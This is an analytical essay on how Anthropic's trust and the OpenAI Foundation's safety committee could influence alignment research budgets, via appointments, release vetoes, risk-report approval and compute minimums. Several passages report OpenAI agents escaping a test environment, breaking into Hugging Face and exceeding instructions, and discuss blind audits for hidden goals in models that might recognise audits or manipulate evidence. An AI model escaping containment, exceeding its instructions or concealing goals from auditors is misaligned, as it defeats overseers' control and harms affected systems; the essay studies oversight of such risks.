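Outsiders had to guess at many of the trust agreement's terms until Anthropic filed it with its prospectus on October 26, 2026, and some of what they wrote is now out of date. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an account by the trust's outside lawyers, described a plan for the trust to elect three of five directors. Four days before the filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, said that the terms were secret and that the trust could block important decisions. The filing made the terms public, and the claim about blocking decisions is too broad. The trustees have a say over certain risk reports and a right to advance notice of some actions, but to stop most other things they would need the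 directors they elected to act.

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, made the most pointed early criticism of the trust. It warned that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Large investors such as Amazon and Google seemed most likely to use that power, but their shares now carry no vote on ordinary matters, and public investors cannot outvote the founders.

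The essay was right that others could override the trust, but the worry should now be about the founders and staff, who run the company and are best placed to do it. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. In 2023, OpenAI's employees had to threaten to resign to reverse a decision by their board. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's employees would only have to vote with their founders to overrule the trust.

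The essay also noted that the company and some long-standing stockholders could enforce the trust's terms, but did not specify how large a stake the stockholders would need. According to Sharma, an investor or group must hold at least 10% of the voting shares, not counting the trustees' own shares or the founders' special share, for a year before suing and throughout the case. KSL gave Anthropic's expected valuation as $1.5 trillion. Even if only half of the company's stock counted, 10% of that half would be worth about $75 billion. Nobody who first bought shares in the public sale can qualify before November 2027.

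The trustees, the company and the founders' company can also enforce the agreement, without meeting that threshold. So if the trustees neglected alignment research when choosing directors, almost everyone who could sue them would be an insider. It is doubtful that such neglect would even break the agreement, since trustees have to use judgement about whom to appoint.

### OpenAI's overlapping boards

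The OpenAI Foundation formally has more appointment power than Anthropic's trust because it can replace every director of OpenAI Group. But when the arrangement began in October 2025, all but one of the Foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on OpenAI Group's board, so they would have had to remove themselves to replace the whole board.

Zico Kolter was the only director who sat solely on the Foundation's board until Paul Christiano joined in September 2026, so there are now at least two. If the other seven directors have stayed the same, the Foundation has nine, and a simple majority is five. To replace anyone, Kolter and Christiano would need votes from three of the seven directors who sit on both boards. They would still need three if Altman stood aside, because a majority of eight is also five.

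The overlap has the advantage that the seven people who serve on both boards hear about the company's plans first-hand, while Anthropic's trustees have to find out from others how well their directors are doing. But those seven are unlikely to conclude, as Foundation directors, that they have been neglecting alignment research as Group directors.

### Why shared aims may work better than threats

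A chief executive who wants the research done does not have to be threatened into doing it. In the compute model, a body that wants 20% of compute to go to long-horizon alignment work can push a chief executive who prefers 2% up to 10%, if dismissal costs the body 100. If it instead appointed someone who wanted 16%, it would get 16% regardless of the dismissal cost.

The gain is larger still for details that directors can't observe. A chief executive who resents the target may relabel other work as alignment research, or meet the total by funding whichever projects help the products most. One who cares about the research has no reason to do either, and will also notice when a promising team is short of chips, which directors can't see from a quarterly total.

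Aghion and Tirole's theory of authority supports the same conclusion. In the earlier example, the managers' favourite project was worth 60% as much to the directors as the directors' own favourite, and the directors got about 59% of the best possible value. If they appointed managers whose favourite was worth 90% as much, they would get about 83% without learning more about the research. Premise 2 is then a reason to choose the managers very carefully.

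This assumes that the trustees can recognise people who share their aim. Candidates know what trustees hope to hear and can easily praise alignment research in an interview. A long record of doing the research, or of funding it when money was short, is much harder to fake. But few people with such a record have also run a large company, so requiring both leaves very few candidates.

### What gets lost between trustees and managers

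A body that chooses directors well still does not choose the research managers. Suppose each person chosen wants a share closer to 2% than the people who chose them, keeping 80% of their distance above 2%. Trustees who want 20% would then choose directors who want 16.4%. Those directors would choose a chief executive who wants 13.5%, whose managers would want 11.2%. These figures depend heavily on the 80% assumption.

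| Preserved at each handover | Share the managers want |
|---|---|
| 100% | 20% |
| 90% | 15.1% |
| 80% | 11.2% |
| 50% | 4.3% |

With a dismissal cost of 100, selection achieves more than the threat of dismissal as long as each handover preserves more than about 76%. With a cost of 25, when the threat alone secures 15%, each handover would have to preserve about 90%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show that appointment power is most useful to a body for which dismissing anyone would be too damaging. A body can also use both powers, by threatening to dismiss a chief executive who turns out to want less than expected.

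It is hard to tell how much Anthropic's trust preserves at the first handover. The three directors it had elected by October came from entertainment, government and medicine. Neither they nor the four trustees are alignment researchers. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust, runs a global health organisation, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a physicist at Harvard. When Anthropic announced Bernanke's appointment, Daniela Amodei said his judgement would help the company respond to AI's effects on workforces and economies.

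People from other fields can care about alignment research, and a company of Anthropic's size needs directors who understand finance and government. The founders may also want as much of this research as the trustees do, which would leave the trustees nothing to correct. But then the founders deserve the credit for Anthropic's alignment work, and that work is weak evidence about the value of appointment power. A test of that power would require a chief executive who wanted to cut the research and trustees who chose directors to prevent it.

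Such a test could take a long time. The trust's fourth board seat was empty for at least four months in 2026, long enough for a lab with quarterly budgets to reallocate its compute at least once. New directors would then have to persuade the chief executive or appoint a new one. KSL reported that once the founders' special share is gone, Anthropic's directors will serve staggered three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election at a time. The trustees could move faster by removing directors mid-term, if the rules then allow it.

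Directors' views also change. A director who joins out of concern for alignment hears at every meeting about customers, competitors and the price of chips, and may come to believe that the research can wait a year. The trustees can replace that director with little disruption, since hardly any employee would resign over the loss of an outside director. The trust can therefore hold its directors quite closely to its aims, provided it learns how they vote, but those directors have much less control over the chief executive.

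### An alignment researcher without a vote

Paul Christiano's appointment is a harder case for the sceptic, because it removes doubts about whether the director understands the research or would still care about alignment after a few meetings about revenue. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at about 4% within a year and 15% within three. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level.

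But his formal position is weak. He has one vote on the Foundation's board and none on the Group's, where he is only an observer. He also sits on the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which has authority over safety and security decisions, including model releases. If he thought the company should double its long-horizon alignment research, he could say so at meetings of either board or the committee. To force the change through appointments, he would need four other Foundation directors to join him in replacing some of the company's directors, and the new directors would then have to persuade or replace Altman.

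Christiano's knowledge may matter more than his vote. He can tell whether a refused request for compute delayed an important experiment or a dull one, and he can explain why to the other directors. Suppose his advice doubled the share of research decisions that the directors understood, from one in ten to one in five. In the example from Aghion and Tirole's theory, that would raise the directors' payoff from about 59% to 63% of the best possible value. They would gain much more from having managers who shared their aims, and even the smaller gain assumes that they could act on his advice.

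Christiano appears to share some aims with Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, who helps rank OpenAI's projects. In a passage about fears that rapid AI self-improvement would be incompatible with safe development, Christiano wrote that a recent post by Pachocki had resonated with him. He also found the rest of the board and the company's leaders encouraging on these issues. If Christiano persuaded Pachocki that an alignment project deserved more chips, the project could move up the rankings within two months, without a vote by either board.

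That would be real influence over the research portfolio, but the power to appoint directors would have contributed only the introduction. A trusted adviser without a board seat could do the same, although a director has a better claim to be heard and to see the company's records. The influence would last only as long as Pachocki agreed and had the chips to give.

If Christiano's forecasts are right, there is also little time to influence research this way. He cited OpenAI's prediction that AI might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months, and thought it could take anywhere from several months to several years. A lab that budgets compute quarterly would set six budgets in 18 months. A new director could influence some of them by persuasion, but a body that had to replace directors, then a chief executive, then research managers would probably be too late to influence most of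 them.

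## Powers to stop a release or approve a risk report

Replacing directors takes months, but a mission-lock body may be able to influence a lab without replacing anyone. OpenAI's Foundation and Anthropic's trust now have powers over models and documents as well as people. They can use some of these powers in limited ways, such as asking for another test or delaying a model's release by a week. Premise 1, that a mission-lock body's main powers are over who holds office, is therefore weaker than it was in 2023. If the newer powers also affect the research portfolio, the weakness of removal power matters much less.

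### What OpenAI's committee can require

OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 depended on California's attorney general, who supervises charities in the state, not objecting. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) lets the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when a model meets the company's own risk thresholds. The company also had to sign a contract giving the committee an effective approval right over its actions on safety and security. On those matters the company's directors must consider only the mission, so stockholders have little basis to complain that a director neglected their interests by delaying a profitable model.

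Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for severe risks from its models, management first decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and the committee can then intervene. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses each model and recommends safeguards, and Altman or someone he designates makes the decision. Managers therefore choose most of the tests and write up the results before the committee forms a view. The committee is still better placed than the voters in Romer and Rosenthal's model, who could only accept or reject a budget, because it can name the safeguards it wants.

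A delay also harms the mission far less than a dismissal, so in the compute model the committee could credibly threaten a delay over a much smaller shortfall in alignment research. Even a chief executive who didn't care about losing a bonus would mind a delay to the company's best AI model.

This works only if the committee can use a delay for that purpose. Its remit covers "model development and deployment", which could be read broadly to include research. But Not For Private Gain (2026) pointed out that OpenAI has not publicly explained what it counts as a safety and security decision. An approval right is also poorly suited to neglect, because when managers turn down an alignment team's request for chips, there is no proposed action for the committee to approve. The committee could call more alignment research a safety measure for later models, but executives could reply that it has nothing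 to do with the model under review.

The power to halt releases is fairly secure. The committee's authority rests on a resolution that the nonprofit's board passed in September 2024. Nine of that board's eleven members also sit on the company's board, according to the critics' website *OpenAI Report Card*. Any material change to the committee's authority requires advance notice to the attorney general. Abolishing the power to halt releases would violate the memorandum, which neither side can end alone.

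### How the committee has used its powers

Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. He said its requests for information had ended up delaying a model "many other times", and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain, which quoted this testimony, criticizes the restructuring and had no reason to flatter the committee.

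The testimony shows that these bodies hold more than all-or-nothing powers over people. It is much weaker evidence of how strong the newer powers are, because the models, the dates and the reasons for the delays are not public. Executives may have given way because they accepted the committee's authority, or because the delays were short and had little effect on the business. Some of the delays may also predate the memorandum.

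The informal delays suggest that the committee can slow a release just by asking a question. If its members asked before every review what the alignment researchers had learned since the last one, managers would have a reason to make sure the researchers had something to report.

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said that the committee was overseeing its review of the incident, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The company then took several steps of the kind the committee could have ordered:

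- It paused two weeks of reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, and put its largest planned run on hold, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. It restarted its largest run on August 28.
- On September 1 it announced in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* that its Astra model could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Astra was the first model to reach the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and so needed stronger safeguards.
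- In late September it paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions. It then delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*.

There is no public record of the committee ordering any of these steps. Beaumont attributes the September delay to concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers and does not mention the committee. The committee may still have had some influence, because executives who expect a veto have good reason to act before it comes. To outsiders, that would look the same as a company acting entirely on its own judgement.

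The break-in also happened during testing, too early for a release veto to prevent it. Staff had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on June 27 but advised that stopping it was unnecessary. After agents crashed a server on July 4, the company patched it and resumed testing three days later. OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' reasoning were not running on these evaluations. Nobody outside the company knows whether the committee had heard about the earlier problems. To influence decisions that employees make within days, the committee would have needed rules already in place or someone on the spot to alert it.

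The committee may have no such person. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had staff to help them oversee the company. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, said the deal was meant to give the committee a "pretty active role" (Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025)). But Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in 2026 that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". If the other directors agree, the committee is unlikely to use its powers fully.

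### When Anthropic's trust must approve a risk report

At Anthropic, management makes the initial decision and usually the final one. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months describing what its models can do, what safeguards they have, and whether their benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and which development or deployment plans can go ahead. They then send their decision, the report and the internal feedback on it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

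The exception concerns what the policy calls marginal risk. Anthropic might conclude that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, but that its new model adds little risk because competitors already sell similar ones. If this argument plays "a major role" in the decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both approve the report. The requirement makes sense because every lab could make the same argument at once, and then none would stop.

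The policy does not specify who judges whether the argument played a major role. Presumably the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer do, and they could avoid a vote by basing their case mainly on the company's safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an account of the policy by the outside research group GovAI, described the trigger as any decision based partly on marginal risk, which is broader than the policy's own wording. Trustees might prefer that version.

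Risk Reports also follow a separate timetable from model releases. The policy does not say what would happen to models already on sale if the trust refused to approve a report on them. Sharma similarly asked how management, the board and the trust would resolve a disagreement. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement in the prospectus to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. The policy is voluntary, and the board can change it after consulting the trust, so the security of the trustees' veto depends on their influence over the board.

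The trustees' other powers under the policy are newer. According to Anthropic (2026), an April update let the trust request an outside review of a Risk Report, required the trust's approval of the reviewers, and guaranteed it regular briefings. Reviewers can have no financial interest in Anthropic. They see the report with almost nothing removed, and the company asks them to comment within 30 days. The power to request a review may be more useful than the veto for influencing research, because trustees can ask for a review of just the alignment section and get an expert opinion on the quality of its evidence without stopping anything.

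The trust's right to advance notice of certain company actions gives the trustees time to question executives but no power to block them. California's attorney general has a similar right at OpenAI to at least 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change in who controls the company or in its mission. Such rights suit rare changes to a company's structure but are of little use against a quarterly budget that gives one research team fewer chips.

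### What a veto does to safety research

A release veto gives management a strong reason to pay for whatever gets a model approved. Suppose each week of delay costs a lab $100 million, and $30 million of extra testing would shorten the expected delay by a week. The testing would then save the lab an expected $70 million. Spending the same $30 million on a problem that may take five years to solve would not bring the release closer, so the veto gives management no new reason to do it.

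The effect on long-horizon research depends on where the lab finds the resources for extra testing. Suppose the lab has 100 units of compute for safety, 60 for testing and safeguards and 40 for long-horizon alignment research, and approval requires 30 more units of testing. If the company adds 30 units, the long-horizon work keeps its 40, although its share of safety compute falls from 40% to 31%. If the lab takes the 30 units from the long-horizon work, that work falls to 10. Staff are harder to add than chips, because the people who could run difficult safety tests at short notice are often the alignment researchers.

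Anthropic has described something similar. The first version of its policy required comprehensive testing every three months. In October 2024 the company extended the interval to as much as six months, saying the old schedule had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more thorough testing and better methods. Anthropic was justifying a looser rule for itself, and the pressure came from a deadline rather than a veto. But if a testing deadline can crowd out work on better tests, it could more easily crowd out research unrelated to the next model.

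OpenAI's response to the July incident also required a lot of computation, with its new monitoring adding about 20% in compute overhead (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). That compute may not have come from alignment research, but nobody could use it for research of any kind. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes safeguards that include isolated test environments, alignment tests, monitoring and blocking, all of which help to manage models the company already has.

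California law adds to the pressure because OpenAI can face penalties for breaking its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to comply with the state's AI safety law. According to Not For Private Gain, that framework is narrower than the Preparedness Framework and applies mostly to models that OpenAI has released to outsiders. An executive who wants to avoid both a veto and a fine will therefore attend to releases first.

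The veto does benefit some alignment research, but it favours work that can produce results before a launch. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, its August plan for stronger safeguards, included advancing alignment research alongside better security and monitoring. When OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had become more persistent at completing tasks and that the company had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Getting a persistent model to respect limits is an alignment problem, and because the release depends on solving it, the researchers working on it can expect to get their chips. Their methods may well help with later models too.

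The committee's veto may not even protect all the near-term work. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained. If the newspaper was right, the veto did not stop OpenAI from disbanding a team whose work the committee presumably relied on. That would not prove that testing had suffered, because managers could have moved the work elsewhere, as they said they had done with the Superalignment team's work.

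### Making approval depend on long-horizon research

A committee could use the same incentive to help long-horizon research. It might announce that it will approve the next generation of models only if researchers can show by then that they can find hidden goals in an AI system. Management would have to fund that work to release the models. Christiano, who could judge the results for OpenAI's committee, has written that developers can slow development when necessary and share evidence about how well their safety measures work.

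Some evidence suggests that targets can get ambitious research started. Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals that it does not treat as hard commitments. It hopes they will act as a "forcing function" for work that is otherwise hard to prioritise because it competes with immediate commercial aims. In April 2026 the company reported that it had launched its planned "moonshot" research projects, which aim at unprecedented levels of security. The trust receives the roadmap but does not have to approve it. If approval of a model depended on such goals, executives would find them harder to postpone. But launching a project is an easy goal to check, and long-horizon alignment research needs goals based on what the project found.

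The committee would need to set the test for this evidence before the company trained the model, so that managers could not pick one their methods already passed. One option is a blind audit, in which one group trains a set of models, some with hidden goals, and another group tries to identify which ones have them. To be 95% confident that the auditors miss fewer than 5% of the models with hidden goals, the committee would need to see them catch 59 in a row. To bring the figure below 1%, they would have to catch 299. The set would also need models without hidden goals, since auditors who flagged every model would never miss one. Running hundreds of such audits on frontier models would be very expensive, while smaller models would be cheaper but less representative.

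Even a perfect score would apply only to goals that someone had planted in today's models. Long-horizon research is about future models that are more capable and might recognise an audit. The committee would therefore want to see methods developed on one generation of models work on the next without adjustment. That is a fair test of whether research lasts, but building a record takes several generations, which may be too slow if OpenAI's 18-month forecast for automating AI research is right.

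Anthropic's policy describes a standard of this kind for models that could automate AI research. The developer should make a strong argument that training has not given the models dangerous goals, or that for some other reason they are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. The argument should allow for the possibility that AI systems have manipulated the evidence. A developer probably could not meet that standard without real progress in long-horizon alignment research. But Anthropic lists the standard as a recommendation for the whole industry and cannot commit to following it alone. In its own plan, Anthropic promises systematic alignment assessments that draw on research into models' inner workings.

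Even current models are hard to judge. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed an earlier threshold for automating AI research, and that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". The company's first policy prescribed details such as using 1% of compute for elicitation (drawing out a model's full abilities during a test), but Anthropic dropped these in 2024 because new research can make a specific method outdated. A committee with a fixed standard could therefore end up enforcing an obsolete test. If the standard were flexible, the committee would have to weigh the managers' arguments case by case, which again requires expertise and time.

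Making approval depend on success also creates a bad incentive. Researchers would choose problems they expected to solve before the launch, and a finding that a promising method does not work would delay the release, even though it might be the most important safety result of the year. The committee could instead require completed studies, whatever they found, and have outside experts judge their quality. Managers would then have no reason to fear a negative result. But to know whether it was requiring enough serious work, the committee would have to decide how many people and chips that work needed.

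## What control of a research budget would require

A mission-lock body controls the budget for a line of work if it can fix how much money, staff or compute that work receives over a stated period, and managers cannot provide less without its consent. A committee that decides how many people and chips a safety study needs before it will approve a model has begun to set the research budget, but only indirectly.

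Budget control differs from weaker arrangements because it requires consent. OpenAI made its 20% pledge and also decided what the pledge meant and whether to keep it. A veto can stop a release but cannot make anyone start an experiment. Advice works only while managers agree with it, even when it comes from a director as expert as Christiano.

To control a research budget, a body must first define the work it wants to protect, because "safety" can cover anything from hidden goals in future models to spam filters. It can then set a minimum for the whole category or decide the amount for each project. It also needs reports that someone other than the managers has checked, and staff who can tell alignment research from product work. Finally, it needs a penalty that it would be willing to impose, which rules out dismissal for most shortfalls. One option is to require the lab to more than make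 up the shortfall, so that a lab that gives the protected work 20 units of compute too few this quarter must give it 30 extra units in the next. Executives would lose compute but keep their jobs, and employees would have little reason to revolt.

The logs that Dean and Larsen proposed could support such reports. The logs would record each research job's owner, chip time, code and datasets, and any other jobs it started. The company could publish figures every two weeks for an outside auditor to verify. The company would also describe about 30 of the projects it had counted as non-capabilities work, chosen at random with each project's chance of selection proportional to its compute. Dean and Larsen want these disclosures to carry legal liability, partly because a chief executive and board would then check the figures more carefully.

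### One trust with three different powers

Suppose a trust oversees a lab that uses 1,000 units of research compute each quarter. Long-horizon alignment research gets 50 units, and the trustees want it to get 150. Their options depend on which power they hold.

| Power | What it could change in a quarter | What the trustees must know | How managers could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal only | Who runs the lab, but probably not the division of compute | Whether the shortfall justifies the turmoil, and whether a successor would do better | Keep the shortfall too small to justify a dismissal |
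| An enforceable 15% minimum | The total for alignment research | How much compute the lab used, and what counts as alignment research | Relabel other work, or provide chips without the staff to use them |
| Approval of each research line | Which projects go ahead, and how much each receives | What each project might find, and what else could use the chips | Bundle projects together, describe them vaguely, or never propose the ones the trustees want |

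If the trustees can only dismiss the chief executive, they may have to accept the 50 units. In the earlier model of threats, a body that would lose 100 by dismissing the chief executive tolerates a gap of ten points, which is the gap between 15% and 5%.

A minimum could take effect within the quarter because labs can move compute quickly. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. But executives can take chips back just as quickly, so the trustees would need figures for the whole quarter, not just the day of the report.

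A 15% minimum for alignment research on a budget of 1,000 units is 150 units. Suppose managers meet it partly by relabelling 50 units of product work, such as training a chatbot to follow formatting instructions, as alignment research. Alignment research then gets 100 units, twice as much as before but a third less than the minimum. Unless someone audits the figures, the trustees will think the minimum has been met.

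Catching relabelling on this scale would depend more on the auditor's expertise than on the size of the sample. If 30 projects were drawn at random in proportion to compute, about a third of the draws would land on relabelled work, and an auditor who could recognise it would have about a 1 in 190,000 chance of missing all of it. If managers described the work so cleverly that the auditor recognised it only one time in ten, that chance would rise to 36%.

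Approving each line gives the trustees the finest control, but it takes far more work. At a lab with 300 projects, as OpenAI had in 2025, reviewing each one for half an hour every quarter would take 150 hours, or nearly four working weeks. Part-time trustees would have to leave most of this to their staff. The trustees would also need the right to amend proposals and add their own. If they could only accept or reject what managers proposed, they would be in the same position as Romer and Rosenthal's voters, and managers could leave out the project the trustees wanted most.

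The minimum gets the trustees most of the compute they want and requires them to know much less. It doesn't let them choose between alignment agendas, but they could reserve 30 of the 150 units for projects chosen by their own experts and leave the other 120 to the lab's alignment researchers. A small staff could probably follow 30 units' worth of work.

### The OpenAI Foundation's own money

Neither Anthropic's trust nor the OpenAI Foundation is known to control its company's budget, but the Foundation is rich enough to pay for alignment research outside OpenAI. The New York Times obtained a tax filing that valued the Foundation's holdings at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). About $140.2 billion was equity in OpenAI and $26.8 billion was rights to more shares. The Foundation started 2025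 with about $14 million on hand.

The OpenAI Foundation has spent very little of its wealth so far. It gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025. In the eight months to early December 2026, it approved $1 billion in grants and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). The approved grants equal about 0.6% of its holdings at the end of 2025. The Foundation has also committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to what it calls AI resilience, but only "in the years ahead", an even vaguer timeline than the four years in the Superalignment pledge.

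Alignment has to compete with other causes for this money. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* lists AI model safety as one of four initial areas within AI resilience, alongside biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people. Zaremba wrote that the early OpenAI team had thought making AI benefit society depended mainly on solving alignment, but that the Foundation now considers alignment "only one part of the puzzle". In mid-2026, the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants across the whole resilience programme. It had announced $100 million for life sciences in April, and *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets in September. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) reports that another $50 million went to 163 community nonprofits.

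Even a small part of the Foundation's wealth could greatly expand independent alignment research. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, runs on a $36 million grant from another funder (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). A billion dollars would pay for 27 grants of that size. In February, OpenAI itself gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund created by a British government institute (Business Today, 2026).

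The OpenAI Foundation is also recruiting people who could help it judge research. Its job listing *Program Officer, AI Model Safety* calls for at least three years' experience in AI safety and current knowledge of alignment research, evaluations and auditing. The job includes finding gaps in what other organisations fund. Someone who can do that for the whole field could probably find gaps in OpenAI's research portfolio, given access to the company's records.

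Outside grants still don't decide what OpenAI's researchers work on, and outsiders cannot study an unreleased model unless the company lets them in. OpenAI has begun to let them in. In November 2026, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced on-site evaluations by Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. These groups assess OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models, but not how it divides its compute. Executives could even use generous grants as an excuse to cut alignment research inside the company, because the Foundation would already be paying for it elsewhere.

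The Foundation's wealth also gives it a reason to be lenient with the company. If a compute minimum reduced OpenAI's value by 1%, the Foundation's equity would lose about $1.4 billion on paper, more than the total of all the grants it approved in those eight months.

### A trust that funds the overseer

Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram, has a different kind of financial protection. In 2019 Meta, then called Facebook, set up a trust to fund the company that runs the Board. Under the Oversight Board Trust's *Deed of Amendment* (2023), the trust is irrevocable and Meta gives up its interest in any money it puts in, so it cannot take the money back if it dislikes a ruling.

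The protection is limited because, with narrow exceptions, nobody has to add money to the trust, and the trustees need Meta's consent to amend the agreement. The trust's purpose also covers only decisions and advice about online content. Its trustees can pay for the Board's work, but they have no say over what Meta spends on anything else.

An AI lab could put money or prepaid compute into a similar trust and let the trustees allocate it to alignment research. Executives could not then take it back for a product launch. But a fixed amount of compute, like the amount pledged to Superalignment, would become a smaller share of the lab's total as the lab grew. The lab would need to bind itself to add more each year, a commitment Meta avoided.

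### Proposals for minimum spending and funded delays

Most published proposals for minimum safety spending rely on company commitments or government rules and don't give a lab's trustees new power. In 2023, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers called on companies and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use, as VentureBeat reported. Their 2024 version asked major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their budgets on assessing and mitigating risks, according to Scimex's *How do we manage the 'extreme risks' posed by advanced AIs?*. A company could satisfy either version without doing any long-horizon alignment research, for instance by spending on misuse filters.

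A more recent proposal, *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), ties the minimum to AI capability. It suggests that labs devote 25% of compute to safety by the time models reach 205 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, and more after that. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 169. The 25% comes from nuclear plants, where safety often accounts for 20% to 30% of capital costs. That is a weak reason to choose the same figure for AI, but tying the minimum to an index score is useful because executives would know in advance when they have to find the compute.

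AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested that the government could require labs to use a minimum percentage of their compute for outside customers and another for safety research, ideally done openly. Labs could use the rest to make models more capable. If the minimum for customers were 100%, frontier development would stop.

The effect of a minimum for work that does not advance capabilities depends on whether it is a percentage of research compute or of all compute. Dean and Larsen's illustrative lab uses 68% of its compute for research, but only 4 of those 68 percentage points go to such work. A minimum of 15% of research compute would raise the work's share of all compute to about 10%, while a minimum of 25% of all compute would raise it to 25%.

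To make delays affordable, Sharma proposed that the chief financial officer model a 90-day delay before a board approves a launch, including the computing bills that would continue, the company's obligations to customers, and the effects on cash and pay. If each week of delay cost $100 million, the company would need about $1.3 billion to cover the full 90 days. Trustees could threaten a delay more credibly if they knew the lab had set that money aside. Sharma would also require anyone who overrides a pause to record the reasons before the release, so that a chief executive could not go ahead first and explain later.

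### The case against outside control

Trustees may be worse at choosing research than the managers they overrule. Trustees who, like Anthropic's, are not alignment researchers could keep funding an agenda for years after specialists had lost faith in it. Frequent overruling could also discourage the lab's researchers, as Aghion and Tirole's theory predicts. These are strong arguments against having trustees approve every project, but much weaker ones against a minimum for alignment research, because the lab's own alignment researchers would still choose the experiments.

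A fixed share can also waste compute when priorities change. Suppose the alignment team can use only 110 of its 150 units one quarter because its best ideas need small experiments. Managers might use the other 40 for pointless work to meet the target. The trustees could avoid this by letting the team save unused units for later.

In Gan's simulations, a regulator who commits to a constant safety share before knowing how well safety research works does almost as well as one who sets the share with that knowledge. The model describes a scenario of rapid AI progress, and its numbers come from judgements about risk, so this result does not show how much a real lab would lose by fixing its share. It also holds only if safety work does not speed up capability research.

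Probably the most serious objection is that this condition is hard to meet, because safety and capabilities work often overlap, as in training on human feedback. Dean and Larsen would count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. Under that rule, managers could relabel much less capabilities work as safety work, but the minimum might exclude valuable alignment research, such as training AI systems to help people check other AI systems. A looser rule could let the minimum pay for ordinary product development.

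Trustees could give mixed projects half credit. If managers passed off 50 units of product work as mixed research, only 25 would count, and the managers would have to find another 25 elsewhere. Half is an arbitrary fraction, though, and honest experts would still disagree about which projects were mixed.

Divided authority can also slow a lab down. If trustees met once a quarter and had to approve every new project, an idea would wait more than six weeks on average, while rivals could start at once. Letting small projects begin without approval would reduce the delay. A minimum share of compute for alignment would not delay any particular project, but it would leave less compute for capability research. If the pace of capability research depends on the square root of its compute, as Gan assumes, then raising alignment's share of research compute from 5% to 15%, entirely at the expense of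 capability research, would slow capability research by about 5%. A lab might be reluctant to accept even that on its own, but a legal minimum for all American labs would not put it at a disadvantage to domestic rivals.

Trustees and managers would also argue about whether particular projects counted towards the minimum. An independent auditor could settle these disputes, but the rules would have to determine who kept the chips in the meantime. If managers kept them, they could win by dragging out the argument until the quarter ended. If the alignment team kept them, managers would have a reason to settle quickly.
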